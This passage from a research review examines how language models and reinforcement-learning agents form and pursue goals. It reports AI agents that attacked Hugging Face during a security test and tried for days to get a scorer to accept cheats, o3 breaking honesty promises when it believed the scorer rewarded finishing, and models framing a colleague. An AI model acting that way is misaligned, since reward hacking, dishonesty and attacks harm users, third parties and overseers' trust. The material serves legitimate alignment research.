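*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined a model's internal activations. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B try to reach a goal square on grids written out as text. On average, 97.3% of its moves were the best available on 7 × 7 grids, and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurred but located the goal to within two squares on average. About 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the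 reconstructed map, which suggests that it often headed for the goal but misrepresented where things were. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because there are only four possible moves. The researchers also could not reliably redirect the model by editing its activations in a few places, so their evidence that the maps guide its behaviour is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban.

In another test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training led it to pursue an object that neither its instructions nor the task gave it a reason to collect. But the experiment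 can't show whether the association came from text or from reward, because GPT-OSS-20B had been trained on both.

Other researchers have measured whether models keep to a goal over time. *Technical Report* (2025) tested models on tasks more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long and found that all of them drifted from their goal to some degree, partly because they increasingly repeated patterns in the text so far. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. They mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given a record in which a weaker model had already drifted. They seem to have continued the behaviour in the record, as pretraining teaches models to do.

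### What reward-trained models are after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' reconstructed motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) likewise reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

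Such agents may be seeking reward itself. They may instead be seeking things that went with reward in training, such as passed tests, as Turner's argument suggests and as happened with the agents that ran past the coin. Or they may be acting out a character that they learned from text, such as a hacker who treats every test as a puzzle to beat. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

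| Situation | Seeks reward | Seeks passed tests | Acts out a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the scorer no longer rewards passing the tests | Does what the scorer now rewards | Still tries to pass the tests | Does what the character would do |
| Nobody is scoring, and the model could frame a colleague | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Does so if the character is dishonest |
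| Training rewards the same cheating, but the instructions allow it | Behaves the same elsewhere | Behaves the same elsewhere | Becomes less dishonest elsewhere, because cheating with permission is not dishonest |

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the first prediction by training two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic scorer used in training rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers could not simply tell a model what the scorer rewarded, because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose what they think the evaluators want to see. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

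Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during its reward training and before any safety training. They gave each version a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the scorer rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the scorer rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
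| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the scorer rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations that involved harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models became more inclined to follow the scorer when it disagreed with users or OpenAI's leadership. When the disagreement did not involve the scorer, their choices changed little, so the late version had not just become better at acting on whatever the documents said.

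The method also gave the right answer for models whose aims the researchers knew. They had trained one copy of GPT-OSS-120B to please the scorer, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it was trained to please. Another copy, trained to exploit loopholes in tests, shifted its behaviour towards the scorer's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

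This is the most direct evidence that reward training changes what a language model pursues. A model whose only goal was to pass tests or finish tasks should have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. But these versions of o3 had not been through safety training, so the result may not apply to the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

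The experiment is closer to contingency degradation than to outcome devaluation, because it changed which action would earn reward, not how much the reward was worth. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that seek the scorer's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. If further documents convinced both kinds of model that the scores no longer had any consequences, only the first kind should keep seeking approval.

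The possibility that the models were acting out a character is harder to rule out. Framing a colleague brought the Olmo models no reward, so playing a dishonest character explains their behaviour better than wanting reward does. However, one cheating model behaved better when Golechha and colleagues told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to act well, as a model that wanted approval might. They caution that the effect was small and that they tested only two models. The late version of o3 could also have been playing an AI that games its scorer, since it could have learned from plenty of writing about such systems. To test between the two explanations, researchers could keep a model's beliefs about the scorer the same and give it records of either an honest or a dishonest assistant at work, much as the hedge-fund experiment gave models the record of a weaker one. A model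 playing a character should follow the example in the record, whereas a model seeking reward should do what it believes the scorer rewards, whichever record it sees.

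## How to build goal formation into a deep-learning agent

A language model starts with goals absorbed from human writing. To build an agent that forms its goals from reward instead, designers have to supply the parts below or set up the training so that the agent develops them.

| Part | Main options | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | A designer's rule, bodily needs, a rule found by search, curiosity | The agent collects reward without doing anything useful |
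| Needs as input | Show the agent its needs, or leave it to infer them | One fast-growing need takes over |
| World model | Build it in, train the agent to predict, or let it form in the agent's memory | The agent acts on outdated or missing information |
| Learned values | One estimate for all needs, or one for each | A value stays high after the outcome has lost its worth |
| Goal selection | A user, a second network or the agent itself chooses | The agent clings to a bad goal or keeps switching |
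| Signal for reaching the goal | An exact match, a resemblance or a fall in need | The agent settles for something that only resembles the goal |

### Rewards found by search

The simplest primary signal is a rule a designer writes, such as one point for each meal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for better rules by imitating evolution. They defined a measure of fitness as a stand-in for reproductive success, then tried thousands of reward functions to find which gave learners the highest fitness over a lifetime.

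Their first world is a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one lifetime to the next, so each agent has to learn where they are. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and a meal removes hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and an agent that has drunk has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. This was the best of 3,240 reward functions:

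| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. A hungry agent gets 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, which gives it a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking lets it eat. An agent rewarded only for being fed could eventually learn this as value spread back from food to water, but such agents had lower fitness throughout their lives. When the reward for quenching thirst was too strong, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

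In another world, food was inside boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than anything else a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while they were empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for being fed had to start learning then.

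This result supports the weak claim, because Singh and colleagues derived a reward that resembles curiosity from a measure of fitness, without using the behaviour it was meant to explain. But they chose the measure themselves, their agents stored values in tables rather than deep networks, and they could test every candidate only because the worlds were tiny. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* replaces the exhaustive search with one that evolves reward functions, and suggests that such searches help most when environments vary or change, or when agents have little time to learn. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) does not score reward functions centrally. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and their age and energy determine whether they die or reproduce, so rewards that help a population grow should spread.

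### Rewards from bodily needs

A designer can also use homeostatic reward, which is the fall in an agent's distance from its set points. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a proof that an agent maximising this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, an agent that starts 5 units from its set point receives a total reward of 5 whether it gets there in one step or goes to 3 units first and then to 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct route still yields 5, but the slower one yields only 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7.

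Deep networks can learn from such a reward. Yoshida (2018) reported that agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some cases from visual input. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida et al. (2021) trained agents that had to control their movements in detail. They found that rewarding the change in distance from the set point worked better than the other homeostatic rewards they tried.

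In a changing world, an agent has to know more than its own needs. In Yoshida (2025), *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, an agent has to keep its energy between −1 and 1 by choosing among three food sources or resting. Only one source has food at any time, and it delivers a meal on 90% of attempts. The food moves about once every 100 steps. Each step uses 0.05 of energy and each meal adds 0.12, so an agent that starts at the set point of 0 dies after 20 steps if it finds no food, and one that eats without a break eventually dies because its energy rises too high.

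Yoshida fixed the agents' weights before testing them. Agents that could sense only their energy survived for long only when the food stayed in one place. Agents with a recurrent network that also received their own last action did much better. When a source stopped providing food, they tried the others, and they rested when they had enough energy. They must have learned from reward to keep track of which source had recently worked, which is a small piece of a world model. Other agents, which also received the last reward as an input, learned fastest.

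It is an open question how much of a world model will form this way. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* hypothesises that the need to keep a body going could lead a network to develop both a world model and active exploration. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers that minimised their unmet needs and the effort of moving showed signs of planning when resources were sparse. Designers can also give an agent part of the model. Yoshida and colleagues propose agents that have to learn where to find food but are given a model of how their own bodies work, much as people can predict when they will be hungry.

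### A network that takes its needs as input

A network can use one set of weights to pursue several aims if its inputs include its current needs. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) tested this in a grid with four rooms, which offer water, food, sleep and play. Each need grows by 1 per step up to a ceiling, and falls to zero when the agent satisfies it. The reward for a resource equals the current need for it, so the best strategy depends on the ceiling.

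| Strategy | Average reward per step with a high ceiling | Average reward per step with a ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go back and forth between two rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Circle through all four rooms | 3.33 | 0.67 |

Networks that received the four needs as input found the best strategy for each ceiling. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained 41 networks with the same rewards but without the needs as input. Only one of these learned to circle through the rooms, although circling was best in most cases, and 13 did worse than an agent that moved at random. Without the needs as input, a network cannot easily predict when the same room will be worth 9 and when it will be worth 1.

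A single network could also learn all the strategies if it received the ceiling as an input, and it could switch between them immediately without changing its weights. After training with ceilings from 1 to 10, the network adopted a new strategy when given a ceiling of 15 for the first time. It circled as before but stayed longer in one room, which raised its average reward from 3.33 to 3.36.

The design fails when one need can outgrow the rest. When Shuvaev and colleagues set the ceiling at 10 for one room, which they compared to smoking, and at 1 for the others, the agent spent most of its time near that room. With a low γ it went straight back in after leaving, and with a higher γ it stayed away longer to let the craving build. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses an alternative that gives each need its own sub-agent with its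 own values. This could make it easier to see which need is driving the agent's behaviour, but the agent would still need a way to choose when the sub-agents' values favour different directions.

Shuvaev's network comes close to meeting the desire criterion for goal-directed action, because its actions depend on its current needs. But it stores a value for each combination of place, action and needs, and does not predict what it will find in a room. If the food went bad while the agent was still hungry, none of its inputs would change, and it would go to the food as before.

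### Curiosity and the changing television

An agent that is rewarded only for eating learns nothing until it finds food. Designers often add a curiosity bonus to encourage it to explore. In a popular version, the agent learns to predict what it will observe next and receives a reward whenever its prediction is wrong, so unfamiliar places become attractive.

*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes how rewarding an agent for surprise can go wrong. In its example, an agent searching a maze for a valuable item comes across a television with a remote control that switches to a random channel at each press. The agent can't predict the next channel, so every press earns a bonus, even after it has seen all the channels many times. It stays in front of the television and never finds the item. Something similar happened in a simulated maze where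 agents carried a laser-like gadget that was useless for their task. An agent rewarded for surprise kept firing it at the walls because the marks were hard to predict.

Savinov and Lillicrap compare this behaviour to procrastination, and it does resemble that of a student who watches videos instead of writing her essay. But this agent is doing what earns the most reward, and it never intended to find the item.

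Their repair rewards novelty instead of surprise. The agent stores what it has observed in a memory, and a second network estimates whether the agent could have reached the current scene from a remembered one in a few steps. The agent receives a bonus only if the scene is far from everything in memory. Once the agent has seen every channel, the television is no longer novel, even if the next channel is unpredictable. In their tests, agents with this bonus explored the maze instead of tagging walls. But the repair depends on the number of channels being limited, because a television with an endless supply of new programmes could keep earning the agent bonuses.

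Rewarding learning progress avoids that problem in principle, because random channels never become easier to predict. But the agent then has to measure its own improvement, which is difficult when its observations are noisy.

### Agents that start with a goal

In the designs so far, reward comes first and any goal comes later. Single-goal contrastive learning instead gives the agent a goal and no reward. A user shows the agent one state to reach, such as a position in a maze or a block in its proper place. Agents trained this way have learned several skills for handling objects before ever reaching the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, set out to explain why these agents explore so well.

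The agent represents each state by a list of numbers, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Training turns the arrow for a situation towards the arrows of the states that later followed it, and away from those of unrelated states. The agent then chooses actions that should lead to states whose arrows point the same way as the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to maximising a hidden reward:

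reward for a state = similarity between its arrow and the goal's arrow

The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At the start of training all the arrows are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. Suppose two rooms both have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal, and the agent explores the left one without finding it. To tell the states in that room apart, training has to remove what they have in common, including their resemblance to the goal. If their similarity to the goal falls to 0.1, the right-hand room becomes more attractive, although the agent has never been there. When the agent reaches the goal, the states on the way there become more similar to it, and the agent can follow them back.

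Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a simple lookup table of arrows, so it does not depend on a deep network. When they replaced the arrows with a single stored number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. They also changed the arrows directly. When they gave a patch of one room the same arrow as the goal, agents often detoured to it, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite arrow, agents avoided it and found another route.

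*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams of agents. In four battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, it was the only method tested that ever succeeded.

Here the goal determines what is rewarding, which reverses the reward-first account. The detours also show how a signal for reaching a goal can mislead an agent that relies on resemblance. But the user supplies the goal, so these agents show how a goal can produce skills, not how an agent could acquire the goal.

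### Agents that invent goals

"Autotelic" agents generate and select their own goals and practise reaching them. Many recent ones use a language model to generate the goals. *HERAKLES* (2025) notes that the number and complexity of possible goals often grow so quickly that learning slows down. Its solution is to have the agent learn simple skills and how to choose between them at the same time, so that it can build on those skills to reach harder goals.

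An agent that writes its own goals may still depend on other people's. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that such an agent's goals remain within limits set by its program and its instructions, even if the instructions are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". Its language model was also trained on text about many human goals. Even so, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that such models do not choose goals as people do. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines whether language agents take up activities of their own when nothing in their program tells them to invent tasks. The agents act in a world that did not exist when their models were trained, so they are less likely to be copying a description of that world, though they could still be copying descriptions of play.

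### Agents that choose their own reward function

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for choosing goals that does not rely on human text. His agent can adopt any state as its goal, and then receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. To compare possible goals, it adds up the prediction errors it expects while pursuing each one:

U = expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

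Each error contains the value of the next state with a plus sign, and the following error contains the same value with a minus sign. If the agent does not update its estimates in the meantime, these terms cancel and leave

U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ ("V hat") is the return it now expects. The agent therefore prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects. Gershman also allows a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α, from 0 to 1, sets the weight the agent gives to value itself. The table applies this to a young violinist, with α at 0.5.

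| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a scale she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Learn a new piece | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Play a concerto tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win a contest she thinks is easy | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.15 |

If she only maximised value, she would play the scale for ever. The rule based on U selects the new piece instead. Once she has learned it and expects to play it well, U falls to 0 and she moves on.

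Gershman wants such a rule to lead an agent to many goals, favour those within its reach, reuse calculations the agent already makes, be hard to cheat, and work the same whether the designer counts hunger as part of the agent or of its surroundings. Cheating is a danger because an agent that chooses its own rewards could assign a high reward to every state. Under this rule, it would soon come to expect high rewards, and U would be 0. The agent could prolong its surprise by learning slowly, but it would then perform worse.

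He cites evidence that people like improvement. They often prefer rising wages to falling ones, for example, even when the rising wages add up to less. He also uses the rule to explain why some people avoid news about their health, while pigeons choose an option with a light that signals early whether food is coming, even when that option brings half as much food. Under the rule, people would avoid information when they expect too much, and pigeons would seek it when they expect too little. The evidence about information is weak unless researchers measure expectations separately, because the rule can explain either choice by assuming that expectations were too high or too low.

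U is also hard to calculate in practice, because the agent has to know V, and V̂ is already its best estimate of V. It would need a separate way to predict where it is about to improve, perhaps from its recent errors on similar goals. Gershman acknowledges that he doesn't yet have a working algorithm. He also expects that an agent that picks a goal and then concentrates on reaching it will persist with some bad goals, and suggests that addiction may involve skilful pursuit of a goal that a person should not have selected.

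The formula gives no special weight to food or safety. Gershman cites setting the record for cleaning three office windows as an example of an arbitrary human goal, and an agent that followed U alone might pursue such a goal and starve. A designer would have to combine the formula with bodily needs.

### A two-need agent on paper

The following design combines these parts in a world small enough to work through by hand. A handle stands in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid. Pushing it left opens a food store in one corner, and pushing it right opens a water store in the opposite corner. Each store is four steps from the handle.

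- **Primary signal:** eating or drinking removes the whole of the corresponding need, and the reward is the amount removed. Illness gives a reward of −6.
- **Needs as input:** the agent observes its hunger and thirst as numbers.
- **World model:** a recurrent network learns to predict what each action leads to, and remembers recent events.
- **Learned values:** the agent stores a value for each action in each situation, for use when it can't predict far enough ahead.
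- **Goal selection:** the agent compares the predicted outcomes, food and water, and adopts the better one. It changes its mind only if the other becomes better by at least 0.5.
- **Signal for reaching the goal:** a separate signal of 1, which trains the agent's walking, arrives only when the need falls, so a store that merely looks right does not count.

Suppose hunger is 4, thirst is 2 and γ is 0.9. Because the reward comes on the fifth step, pushing left is worth 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62 and pushing right is worth 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31, so the agent pushes left.

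Two simpler agents serve as comparisons. Both have only stored values, but one observes its needs, as Shuvaev's network does. During training, hunger at the handle ranges from 2 to 6 and averages 4, while thirst ranges from 0 to 4 and averages 2. All three agents therefore learn to push left in the usual situation. In other rooms they find various objects, some of which make them ill, so that an agent with a memory can learn to record what caused an illness. They never get to use the handle after an illness during training, because that would let them learn a fixed response to it.

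### Three tests of the agent

The researcher freezes the agent's weights, then devalues the outcome by taking the agent to a room without a handle and giving it the store's food, which now makes it ill. When the agent returns to the handle, its hunger is again 4 and its thirst 2. The trial ends as soon as it pushes, so it learns nothing from the result. An agent that predicts both the meal and the illness values a left push at 0.9⁴ × (4 − 6) = −1.31 and pushes right. The stored values still favour left. As a control, copies of each agent eat the same food safely and get ill from something else. They should keep pushing left, which would show that illness alone does not change the choice.

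In this test the agent's needs change, and it arrives at the handle with a hunger of 0 and a thirst of 4, a combination it has never met there. An agent that predicts outcomes pushes right, because food would now bring it no reward. The agent that stores values without receiving its needs as input pushes left. The one that does receive them may well push right, as Shuvaev's network coped with a new ceiling.

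**Removing the reward.** The researcher lets the agents learn again, keeps hunger at 4 and thirst at 2, and leaves the food store empty. If each correction is half the prediction error, it takes ten useless trips for the stored value of pushing left to fall below that of pushing right. An agent with a good model could look for food elsewhere after finding the store empty once or twice.

| Test | Stored values only | Stored values and needs | Model and goal selection |
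|---|---|---|---|
| The food has made the agent ill | Left | Left | Right |
| The agent is thirsty and not hungry | Left | Probably right | Right |
| The food store is empty | Left for ten trips | Left for about ten trips | Soon stops pushing left |

The devaluation test is the most informative. A right push at the first opportunity would show that food had been the agent's goal. As with the single rod suggested for rats, the result could not come from a dislike of the handle. A left push would suggest a habit, but the agent might also have forgotten the illness. The researcher could check by offering it the food directly. If it refused the food but still pushed left, the push would be a habit. The other tests are less decisive, because training can teach an agent what to do for each level of need without any prediction, and an agent with food as its goal might return to an empty store in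 case someone had refilled it.

"Removing the reward" can also mean keeping the number that drives learning at 0 while the food still arrives and satisfies the agent's hunger. If its weights are fixed, an agent that doesn't receive this number as an input could not react to the change. An agent that does receive it, like Yoshida's fastest learners, might stop eating, which would suggest that its goal was the number rather than the food.

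If the full design passed, it would support the middle claim, because the designer supplied the training for a world model and the procedure for choosing goals. To test the strong claim, a researcher would remove both, train a general recurrent network on the same rewards and repeat the devaluation test.

### Arguments for and against building such agents

The main argument for building motivation into an agent is flexibility. *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) explains that an ordinary algorithm with four priorities, such as eating, drinking, playing and sleeping, would have to learn about the world four times, while a network that takes motivation as an input can reuse what it knows. The article describes the hope that this will one day lead to generally intelligent systems that can handle competing tasks as people do. Yoshida and colleagues add that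 an agent with bodily needs can learn to look after several of them without an outsider deciding what to reward, which could be useful in robots.

The same independence can put an agent's needs in conflict with its work. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that robots monitor variables such as energy, heat and motor strain, and uses a weight to balance these against the task. A robot may damage itself if the weight is too low, or abandon a job that someone depends on if it is too high. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives agents bodies that become harder to look after as they deteriorate, so the agents have a strong reason to protect themselves early. The paper explores whether linking agents' internal states can lead them to help one another. If the link also covered people, self-protection would be less of a concern.

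Bastankhah and colleagues argue that nobody can safely use agents with emergent behaviour without knowing what drives it. They offer their forbidden room as a preliminary example of controlling an agent through its representations, and acknowledge that someone could use similar techniques to make an agent behave worse. The method requires the designer to know in advance which states to forbid, but an agent that invents its own goals may find dangerous states the designer never thought of.
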